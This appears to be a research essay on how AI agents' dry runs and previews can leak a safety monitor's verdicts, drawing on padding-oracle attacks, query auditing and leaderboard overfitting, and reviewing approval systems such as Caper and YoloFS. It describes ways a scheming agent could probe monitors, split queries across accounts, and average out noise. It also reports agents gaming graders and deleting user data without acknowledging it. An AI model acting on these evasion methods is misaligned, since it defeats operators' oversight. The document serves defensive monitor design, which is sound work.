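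One step takes less than a microsecond, which ordinary variation in network speed easily hides. AlFardan and Paterson therefore repeated each test about 128 times and compared the results statistically. Recovering a 16-byte block means testing up to 65,536 combinations of two bytes, which takes about 8.4 million connections. The number falls to about 524,000 if the text uses only 64 different characters, as many passwords and cookies do in transit. Malicious code in the victim's browser could open the connections automatically and reduce the number to about 8,000 per byte of a cookie.

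AlFardan and Paterson wrote that the attack in its current form posed no significant danger to ordinary TLS users, since the attacker had to be close to the server and generate enough connections. They considered it fully practical against DTLS, a related protocol that keeps the connection open after an error. *Attack of the week* (2013), a blog post about the result, called the DTLS attack only "borderline practical".

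The case shows how easily experts can dismiss a small leak. Another team had independently noticed the same gap and judged it too small to measure over a network. In 2011, Paterson and two colleagues had proved that this part of TLS was secure if an attacker could not tell why decryption failed. The proof was correct, but real servers didn't meet that condition.

Adding random delays doesn't help, according to AlFardan and Paterson, because an attacker can average them out with more samples. Several vendors chose instead to make the processing take the same time whatever the message contains. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), by a programmer who wrote a patch for OpenSSL, describes how difficult this was. When AlFardan and Paterson tested an early version of the patch, they still found a timing difference. The server needed 18,020 processor cycles to reject a message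 with a lot of padding and 18,004 to reject one with little, because Intel processors divide small numbers faster than large ones. The programmer thought 16 cycles were probably too few to exploit, but removed the difference anyway, having seen two earlier repairs fail.

Such complicated code can also introduce new mistakes. In 2016 researchers found that OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen had created another oracle. *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) says this oracle is very hard to exploit but, contrary to many reports, didn't depend on timing.

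### Authentication before anything else

All of these repairs tried to hide the result of a check that depended on the secret text. The more lasting solution was to reject altered messages before making that check. In the older TLS design, the sender calculated the tag before adding the padding, so the recipient had to remove the padding before checking the tag. Vaudenay proposed that the sender pad the message first, then authenticate and encrypt all of it, so that the recipient doesn't look at the padding until the authenticity check has succeeded.

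An attacker without the key has almost no chance of producing an altered message that passes authentication. The server rejects every attempt, whatever the hidden text is, so the rejections reveal nothing about that text. Vaudenay at first considered authentication excessive, but David Wagner found an attack on a repair that used only a checksum without a key. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, also used Vaudenay's attack to argue for authenticated encryption.

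Adoption took much longer. TLS 1.2 already offered authenticated encryption, but AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites in which only 11.4% supported that version. The current text of the TLS 1.3 standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), allows only authenticated encryption for the data and no longer includes the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked. It also requires all decryption failures to produce the same error and both sides to delete the keys of a failed connection.

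TLS 1.3 still lets a server report that a certificate has expired or that it doesn't support the client's version of the protocol, because these facts don't depend on the encrypted text. The 2026 text adds a general error for cases where the sender wants to conceal the cause, but Rescorla advises developers to use more specific errors when they can. The same division would suit many previews, which could fully explain a documented rule to an agent but reveal very little about a monitor's verdict.

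### Previews as oracles

A preview most resembles a padding oracle when an agent can query it easily and repeatedly and its answers depend on a secret. For example, a dry run might show whether a request would exceed a hidden approval limit. Without the dry run, the agent could find the limit only by deleting real rows or sending requests to an approver, either of which might attract attention. If the limit is documented, it isn't secret, and the dry run just saves an honest agent some time.

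Previews are worse in one respect, because an agent may need far fewer answers. The padding attacks needed thousands or millions to recover an entire message, but an agent needs only one to learn whether a monitor would stop a particular transfer. Limiting each answer to one bit doesn't protect a secret that is only one bit long, and quotas on dry runs do little to hide permissions for the same reason.

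The history of the repairs suggests that removing a verdict from the response may not hide it. Suppose a company sends suspicious requests to a person and lets the rest through automatically. An agent that waits several minutes for a response can guess that its request went to the person, whatever the response contains. The delay is hundreds of millions of times longer than the one in Lucky Thirteen, so the agent doesn't need statistics to detect it. A company whose safety argument assumes that agents can't tell how a monitor judged them should test that assumption, because the 2011 proof relied on a similar one that failed in practice.

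The comparison is weaker when the secret changes. TLS discards its keys after an error, and the attacks on it succeeded only because the same password kept reappearing under new keys. Changing a secret therefore helps only if it makes the answers the attacker already has useless. If a company picks a new approval limit every day between 800 and 1,200 rows, yesterday's answers don't reveal today's limit, but an agent that has learned the range can avoid needing approval by staying below 800 rows.

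It is also weaker when the system logs each question under a known account. An attacker on the network loses only a connection with each wrong guess. But an operator can suspend an agent's account and investigate what it was doing, so a scheming agent could lose more by asking than it would gain from the answer. If someone reads the log, this makes a preview more like Vaudenay's bomb oracle.

The padding attacks were easier to recognize in a log than an agent's previews and dry runs would be. According to Rescorla, decryption failures should never occur between properly working programs unless the network has corrupted a message, so thousands of them are a clear warning, whereas ten dry runs look like careful work. Logging is therefore a better defence against a long series of dry runs than a short one, but several copies of an agent with separate accounts could divide a long series among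 themselves, as the attackers on TLS divided theirs among connections.

Monitors that use a language model may judge the same action differently on different occasions, which makes each answer less informative. If a monitor gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits. At 40%, it carries at most about 0.03 bits, so the agent needs many more questions, but a monitor with that error rate would also be bad at its job. An agent can average out random errors, as AlFardan and Paterson did with network delays.

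The monitor probably makes most of its errors near the threshold and gives consistent verdicts on obviously harmless and obviously harmful actions. An agent would then need many questions to find the exact threshold but only a few to find its rough position, which may be all that a cautious agent needs. Averaging the verdicts fails if the monitor changes between questions, or if its verdicts depend on the agent's earlier actions, including the questions. A monitor that becomes stricter after each odd request is therefore a much less useful oracle than a server that handles each message independently.

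Authenticated encryption, the best fix for the padding attacks, has no direct equivalent for previews. It lets a server reject messages from anyone without the key before examining anything secret. A scheming agent has valid credentials and sends the same dry runs as an honest one, so no similar check can screen out its requests. The operator has to give useful answers to an agent it may not be able to trust, and can only limit how much those answers reveal in total.

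## How databases and leaderboards answer repeated questions

Organizations that publish statistics and those that run machine-learning competitions also have to answer people they can't fully trust. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the highest salary in a department, while keeping each person's data secret. Competition organizers tell participants their programs' scores on test data but not the correct answers. Researchers in both fields have measured how much repeated answers reveal and proved that certain rules limit it. An operator could try the same rules on a preview that includes a monitor's verdict, but some of the assumptions behind the proofs don't hold for such a preview.

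### Refusals that reveal a salary

Suppose a service stores the salaries of Ann, Ben and Cleo, in units of $10,000. Someone asks for the largest of the three, and the service answers 5. The same person then asks for the larger of Ann's and Ben's salaries. There are two possibilities:

- Ann or Ben earns 5. The true answer is 5, which doesn't show what Cleo earns, so the service gives it.
- Both earn less than 5. The true answer would show that Cleo earns exactly 5, so the service refuses.

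The service refuses only in the second case, so anyone who knows its policy can conclude from the refusal that Cleo earns 5. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), later published in a journal as *Denials leak information* (2014).

A refusal can help expose several people's values at once. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three values between 0 and 100, where the service must not let anyone narrow a value down to a range of 1. Someone asks for the sum of the first two values, and the service refuses, which reveals that they are either both close to 0 or both close to 100. The person then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the service answers 50, which would be safe on its own. But now the second value can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49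 and 50. The service exposed all three values with one numerical answer because it didn't account for what its refusal had revealed.

The remedy is for the service to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret data, using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. In the salary example, it checks whether any salaries that fit the first answer would make the second answer revealing. Salaries of 3, 4 and 5 would, so it refuses, whatever Ann, Ben and Cleo really earn. The person asking could have made the same check and predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such a service simulatable because a program with no access to the data could reproduce its decisions.

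The drawback of the simulatable policy is that it refuses more often. If the three salaries are independent draws from the same distribution and no two are equal, Cleo is the top earner a third of the time. The original policy refuses only in those cases, while the simulatable one always refuses. Two thirds of its refusals therefore withhold a harmless answer, at least if only exact salaries count as secret.

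Whether an answer is safe also depends on what the person asking already knows. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a service reveals that x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. These equations have many solutions if the four values can be any numbers, but someone who knows that each is 0 or 1 can work out that w and z are 1 and x and y are 0.

A preview can have the same flaw as the salary service. Suppose a monitor rates how suspicious each request is, from 0 to 100, and blocks anything rated 70 or higher. If the preview shows ratings below 70 and otherwise says "not available", the agent can infer from that phrase that the monitor would block the request. A simulatable preview would show or withhold the rating based on facts the agent already has. For example, it could show ratings for changes to a test system and withhold them for every change to the live one. An honest agent would then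 get no rating for many harmless changes.

A simulatable preview protects the verdict only until the agent sends the real request. A database can refuse to answer a question forever, but a monitor has to allow or block the action, and the agent can usually tell which. The preview therefore only keeps the agent from learning the verdict quietly, without sending a real request. It also can't prevent the agent from predicting verdicts by other means, which may be easy if the agent and the monitor run on the same model.

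A refusal also reveals the secret if its explanation includes it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial tests of language models that already had a protected value in their context. The models leaked the value in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. Because the models started with the value, the tests don't show how often a model would obtain it, but they suggest that a monitor built on a language model shouldn't write its own refusals without a further check.

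### How repeated scores wear out a test

Participants in a competition need scores, so the organizers can't protect the test data by refusing to answer. On Kaggle, a platform for such competitions, participants receive test data without the correct labels and submit their predictions. The public leaderboard shows how well each team did on one part of the test data. Kaggle keeps the scores on the rest private until the end and uses them for the final ranking.

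A score is a fair estimate of how a program will perform on new data if its author knew nothing about the test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains why this changes once participants react to earlier scores. Some changes to a program raise the score only because they happen to suit the specific test examples. Participants keep those changes along with the real improvements, so the public score can keep rising while performance on new data stays the same. This is called overfitting, and it can happen without anyone cheating.

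*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a hypothetical participant who ignores the task and submits random yes-or-no labels. Each submission gets about half of them right, and some do slightly better by luck. The participant keeps the lucky submissions and chooses each label by majority vote across them, which combines their small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the combined list appears to beat chance by an amount on the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

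Kaggle tried to limit overfitting by restricting how often teams could submit and by rounding scores to five decimal places. Rounding can help, but this was much too fine. The attack works if scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 0.016. Five decimal places would be precise enough even with 10 billion labels.

Ordinary participants do much less damage. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an exception, in which a reference model compared with a competitor's own submissions had the best score on the public data (0.856) but one of the worst on the private data (0.832). Small test sets are more vulnerable to overfitting.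 According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

AI agents can submit more often than people and with less effort. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on the model glm-5.2, that wrote a loop to try different settings. It called its grader 128 times and kept the settings that scored best on the hidden data. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) likewise found that search programs driven by language models fit themselves to a reused evaluation, although nobody had told them to attack it. The same could happen with a monitor's verdicts. If an agent revises each blocked plan until the monitor approves it in a preview, it may end up with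 plans whose problems the monitor misses, even if it only wants to finish its task.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's old best by a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a participant's lowest error rate so far is 0.20. The next submission is handled as follows:

1. The leaderboard calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
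2. If the rate is below 0.19, the participant sees it, rounded to the nearest 0.01. A rate of 0.183 appears as 0.18 and becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the participant sees 0.20 again. A rate of 0.195 and a rate of 0.40 produce the same answer.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so if each improvement must lower the error rate by at least 0.01, there can be only about 100 improvements, however many submissions there are. A record of which submissions were improvements, and their scores, is enough to reconstruct everything a participant has seen. By Blum and Hardt's formula, this record takes at most about 1,900 bits after 1,000 submissions and 2,900 after a million. Exact scores with five decimal places can take up to 17 bits each, or about 17 million bits for a million submissions.

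With a suitable margin, the best score the Ladder reports differs from the true one by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. If the leaderboard reports every score, the random-label attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the errors grow but not their actual size. With 4,000 hidden labels, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the error from the attack by 10 and the Ladder's bound by only about 1.13. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. The Ladder's bound is somewhat higher, and they did not settle whether the gap can be closed.

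In practice, choosing one margin for a whole competition is hard, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin from the data. In their simulation, this version kept the bias from the random-label attack small. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the small differences between Kaggle's leaderboard and the Ladder's were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants.

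*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes rules similar to the Ladder's on a leaderboard for AI agents working on mathematical problems. The leaderboard lists a submission only if it improves on the agent's own best, and an agent has to beat the record by a minimum margin to take first place. The organizers wanted to stop trivial changes and rounding differences from altering the ranking, so their rules aren't evidence that the Ladder keeps agents from learning hidden data.

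The Ladder would work badly in a preview. Suppose a preview reports a monitor's suspicion rating only when it is at least 10 points below the lowest rating the agent has seen. The agent would see only about ten different ratings, however often it asked. But an honest agent whose first request was rated 20 would still see 20 when it previewed something the monitor rated 90, so it would get no warning.

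The Ladder stops competition participants from mistaking luck for progress, but it still lets them find out when they have really improved. A scheming agent wants to know when its plan has become less suspicious to the monitor, and the Ladder would confirm every large improvement of this kind. The Ladder is better suited to a company that repeatedly adjusts an agent and checks each version against the same hidden safety test. Hardt describes a similar use, in which a company tests improvements to an internal system on one benchmark.

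Blum and Hardt's simplest leaderboard, which keeps a separate record for each team, also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Companies often run many copies of the same agent, so an operator would have to keep one record for all of them. Blum and Hardt suggest a comparable version that keeps a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team.

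### Several scores at once

The Ladder's guarantee covers a single score, but many benchmarks now report results on several tasks. A submission that is mediocre overall may be the best at translation, or for someone who cares mainly about translation and cost. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can weight the criteria as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the test data needed still grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the data needed grows with √k, as it does when a service must answer arbitrary questions accurately. This is true even if the benchmark names only the winner.

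Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks for language models, using up to 32,768 submissions. Each submission answered every prompt with one of two existing models, picked at random for each prompt. They then combined the successful submissions by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. The result came first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of cases when the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score. This rose to 95.2% when the benchmark showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

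The first figure is high partly because those benchmarks revealed every record, however small. On one of them, HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced the rate to 8.4% for the overall score, but only to 66.8% for the task-by-task results. Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which adds noise and releases a result only if it is clearly the best under some weighting of the criteria. They do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development, as opposed to a deliberate attack.

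A monitor may also produce several ratings, such as separate ones for data theft, sabotage and deception. Showing them all would help an honest agent see what to change, but it would also give a scheming agent more ways to measure its progress. A single combined rating would reveal less. However, Allouah and Duchi's result suggests that hiding the numbers might not be enough if the preview still showed which of the agent's plans ranked best on each criterion.

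### The reusable holdout

In data analysis, a holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check conclusions drawn from the rest, the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to use one holdout many times. The analyst has full access to the training data but can only question the holdout through a program called Thresholdout. For example, the analyst may ask how often a certain rule predicts an illness correctly:

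1. Thresholdout calculates the answer on both sets of data and compares them.
2. If they differ by less than a small tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training result. The analyst already had that number and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

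The program also adds noise to the tolerance so the analyst can't find the exact point where the answer changes. The method relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much effect on the answers.

Most questions use almost none of the budget under this system. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that do use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents this budget as a limitation and proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

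Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no program could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to help select 500 of 10,000 variables got a reported accuracy of over 63% on that same holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the truth. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good predictor. The experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so the results show that the method can work in practice but don't come with its full guarantee.

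A simpler version, SparseValidate, reports only whether a conclusion fails a check, and limits the number of questions and failures. If an analyst may ask 1,000 questions and the service stops after five failures, there are at most 1,000^5 possible series of answers, or about 50 bits of information. Without the limit on failures, the answers could carry up to 1,000 bits.

Of the three remedies, this one seems the most useful for previews. A company could publish simple rules for its agents and keep its full monitor private. Previews would be based on the published rules whenever the monitor gave the same result, and each difference a preview revealed would count against the agent's budget. An honest agent that followed the rules would rarely use up its budget, however often it previewed. An agent that searched for the monitor's hidden rules would run out quickly, giving a reviewer a reason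 to look at its log.

The mathematical guarantee wouldn't carry over, however. Differential privacy can hide one record among thousands because an average with a little noise added is still useful. A monitor's threshold affects every verdict near it, so enough noise to hide the threshold would also make many of those verdicts wrong. Even a small budget may be too large, since five true disagreements could be enough for a scheming agent.

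An operator would also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the preview stopped working, an honest agent on a long task would lose its protection against accidents. If many copies shared a budget, one could use it up for the rest. The preview could instead withhold only the verdict and still show which rows a deletion would remove.

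## Caper, a trial run shown to a reviewer before the agent

Budgets, noise and simulatable refusals all limit what a preview tells the agent that asked for it. An operator can also send the preview to a reviewer first. Caper, a research system from Singapore Management University, runs each of an agent's shell commands in a sandbox and shows the effects to a separate approver. The agent gets the output only if the approver allows the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Caper with six existing systems, and its results are some of the most direct evidence of how much harm previews can prevent.

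### One command in two workspaces

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the routine command `make clean && make`. What the command deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. Wu and colleagues give an example with two workspaces. In one, the command deletes only the `build` folder, which holds files that the compiler can produce again. In the other, it deletes the source code and the project's version history. An approver that sees only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart, because the text is the same in both.

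Many approvers decide from text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of the prompts. In auto mode, fixed rules and a language model decide instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. But the model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so, like the users it replaced, it has to judge a command without first seeing what the command does.

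*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the text of commands and missed their effects. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, some or all of the data was permanently lost. These are cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so they don't show how often agents cause damage.

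### From snapshot to decision

When an agent proposes a command, Caper goes through these steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the sandbox that holds the agent's project. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads and changes, and which connections it attempts. It holds back the output, so the agent doesn't see anything yet.
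3. It condenses the record into a short report of the effects.
4. The approver, a separate language model, reads the report together with the user's request, the conversation so far and the command. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent gets the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to choose a safer alternative.

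An allowed command runs only once, so the effects the approver judged are the ones kept in the project, much as with a saved Terraform plan.

The full record of a command is usually too long to be useful. In one set of tests, its median size was 62.5 KB, compared with 0.9 KB for the report. The report includes lasting changes to files, attempted connections and any output, and lists the files that the responsible program had read beforehand. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also notes when a program reads passwords or keys, even if nothing else happened.

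In one test, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, supposedly to check which other software the project needed. Caper's report showed that the script had read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to the internet. Nothing in the request or the command indicated this. The approver blocked the script because it went beyond a dependency check. The report gives the type of a credential but never its value. This is a sensible precaution because language models sometimes quote a protected value while refusing to reveal it.

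The process adds little delay. The approver typically takes about 3 seconds per command, and the sandbox adds half a second if the command goes ahead and 1.5 seconds if it doesn't. Model calls cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone.

### How much harm Caper prevented

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks set in small software projects, and the Caper tests used the 682 that need only shell commands. In each task a user makes a legitimate request, but the agent could easily do harm while carrying it out. Some projects contain malicious instructions. Others offer a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do, or contain a warning that an otherwise ordinary request is dangerous. SABER is largely a test of accidental harm, because when Hu and colleagues tested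 13 models, 47.7% of the harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task and 25.4% from following planted instructions.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends a smaller set of tasks by Zhong and colleagues. A user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to format code or build a program. The tool does this but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. Wu and colleagues hid the harmful part in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the tool in a twin is always a mistake, so an approver can't do well by blocking everything.

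| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode was the best competing system on SABER. Each system attempted each task only once, but the difference between Caper and auto mode is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (5.0% to 9.1% for Caper and 12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode).

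The comparison inside Claude Code shows the preview's own contribution more clearly, because both versions used the same agent and approver model. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm on SABER by about a third. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it.

The gain on YoloFS-Ext is much larger partly because its commands are designed never to reveal the harm, which puts any approver that relies on text at a disadvantage. SABER is more varied, and another team built it, although Wu and colleagues changed its grading rules after finding mistakes. The original rules sometimes counted a script as harmful when the agent had written it but never run it. Under those rules, Caper left 9.0% of tasks harmed and auto mode left 16.0%, so the ranking doesn't depend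 on the changes.

On SABER, Caper also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely to 48.6%, from 57.4% without approval. The agent declined or paused to ask the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. The share of tasks that ended without harm, but also without success or a good reason to stop, rose from 13.7% to 25.5%. For every 100 tasks, Caper prevented harm in 13 and reduced safe completions by about 9.

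On YoloFS-Ext, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 17.6% without approval, because it could often find another way to do the task after a block. In one task, a compiled tool copied a program to a test folder but also replaced some of the original source code with a comment. The approver saw the changed lines and blocked the tool. The agent then copied the files itself and left the source code intact.

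The 1.0% block rate for harmless twins probably makes Caper look more selective than it would be in ordinary use, because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% of tasks ended in harm when there was no approver. Some of those blocks must have stopped commands that would have done no lasting damage, but the number is unknown because SABER has no harmless twins.

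The benefit also varied with the type of harm. Leaks of information fell from 27.2% of the relevant tasks to 4.3%, and tampering with code fell from 16.7% to 2.6%. Destruction of files fell only from 14.9% to 10.6%, and CARE, a checker based mainly on fixed rules, did slightly better at 8.5%. Each category contains few tasks, so the differences between systems are uncertain. Still, the small gain for deleted files is surprising, because that is where a preview seems most obviously useful.

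### Observed and predicted effects

A cheaper kind of preview would have a model predict the effects without running the command. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext by giving the same approver different evidence in addition to the conversation:

| Evidence | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

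A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. Harm was even lower than with observed effects, but only by four tasks. The approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. The model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin that used one. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins that used a plain script, which the model could read. A prediction was apparently enough for the approver to stop a dangerous command but not enough for it to allow a safe one.

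False blocks can themselves cause harm, because people turn off safeguards that get in their way. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users would probably soon turn off an approver that blocks six out of ten harmless commands.

Observed effects are useful only if the approver can interpret them. Showing them to a weaker approver model reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have reassured the weaker model even when it shouldn't have. Removing the changed lines from Caper's reports also raised harm, from 7.8% to 13.7%, because the approver could no longer tell an ordinary edit from one that wiped out a file's contents.

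More context didn't help. An approver that had the effects and the command, but not the user's request or the conversation, let harm through in only 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. In YoloFS-Ext, the harm is always damage to a file unrelated to the request, so the approver can recognize it without knowing what the user wanted. That wouldn't work where the same deletion might be either a mistake or what the user asked for.

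### Showing the effects to the agent

YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, gives the preview to the agent itself. After each command the agent gets a summary of the changed files, and it can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Only the user can make the changes permanent. By default the agent also needs the user's permission to open files outside the project, such as login keys, because reading a secret can't be undone.

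Zhong and colleagues tested this with Claude Code on 11 tasks with hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. In one of them, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as normal. The user could still have rejected the change in the final review.

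In the Caper tests, the agent used YoloFS to undo something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. So the summary helped a great deal when the agent recognized a problem, but the agent missed the problem about a third of the time. Undoing a command also tended to leave the job unfinished. Only 22.5% of the tasks with YoloFS ended with the work done and the files intact, compared with 60.8% with Caper.

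This comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues judged the staged files before the user's final review, a central part of the design. Their version also blocked nothing, so it left out the permission requests for sensitive files. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval at all, which they attribute to the fact that an agent can't take back a credential it has sent. An attentive user might have stopped some of those leaks. *Flowsh* (2026) also holds back file changes and, if they break a rule, lists the files for the user to approve or reject.

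Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared the two uses of a preview more directly, though their previews showed predicted effects. The agent could consult a prediction before acting in one version, while in the other the prediction determined whether the action could go ahead. On digital office-style tasks, consulting predictions changed four models' safety scores by between -3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. Blocking actions based on predictions raised all four scores, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but took about six times as many tokens as using no predictions. On simulated household tasks, neither version helped consistently.

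On the digital tasks, the agents changed their planned action in roughly nine out of ten cases after consulting a prediction, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of cases. Together with the YoloFS results, this suggests that an agent is often a poor judge of its own preview, even when it has no hidden aim.

A scheming agent would also learn less about the state of the system with Caper than with YoloFS. With YoloFS, the agent learns the effects of every command, including those it undoes. A user can find the undone changes in the log later, but by then the agent already has the information. With Caper, the agent never gets the output of a blocked command.

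Caper does give the agent the approver's verdict on every command, and the reason for a block may reveal more about how the approver decides. On SABER, the agent submitted about ten commands per task and the approver blocked almost a quarter of them, or two or three per task on average. This information is nearly the opposite of what a dry run in AWS or Kubernetes normally reveals.

Any approver that blocks actions reveals some of its verdicts to the agent. Caper's rollback also lets the agent continue from where it was, so it loses little from a blocked attempt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The company presents this as a way forward for an agent that is stuck, but it also limits how many checks the agent can fail before a person is brought in.

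### Undoing an action or delaying it

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier approach, *GoEx*, in which the agent acts first and a person checks the result. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that produces it. GoEx therefore tries to keep a way to undo each action. It can leave a database change uncommitted until the user confirms it. For an online service, it looks for an action that reverses the first, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just sent.

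Developers can supply these opposite actions in advance, or a language model can suggest them. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a model's suggestion comes with no guarantee and may be wrong the first time. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no opposite. For these, GoEx limits what the agent may do, for instance by letting it read emails but not send them. Patil and colleagues also suggest that more services offer dry runs like those in AWS and Kubernetes, so that users could see the result of an agent's action before agreeing to it.

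Cordon (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) delays actions that it couldn't undo. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the task as a whole before it saves the files or sends anything. Suppose an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may contain something derived from the key. Cordon tracks where the information in the message came from, which an approver looking at one command at a time could easily miss.

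Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It stopped all 45 before any harm became permanent, while rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Agents also did about as well on two ordinary benchmarks with Cordon as without it, which is more reassuring. An outbox suits notifications, but an agent often needs the answer to a request before it can continue.

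### Outside the sandbox and outside the threat model

Caper's rollback restores only the files in the container. Wu and colleagues disabled the network during their tests because nobody can roll back a message that has reached another computer. A company could allow connections to approved sources, such as a library of software packages, but Caper still could not roll back changes to a cloud server or a live database. For those, the approver would need a preview from the service itself, such as a Terraform plan. Caper also covers only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the agent's other safeguards.

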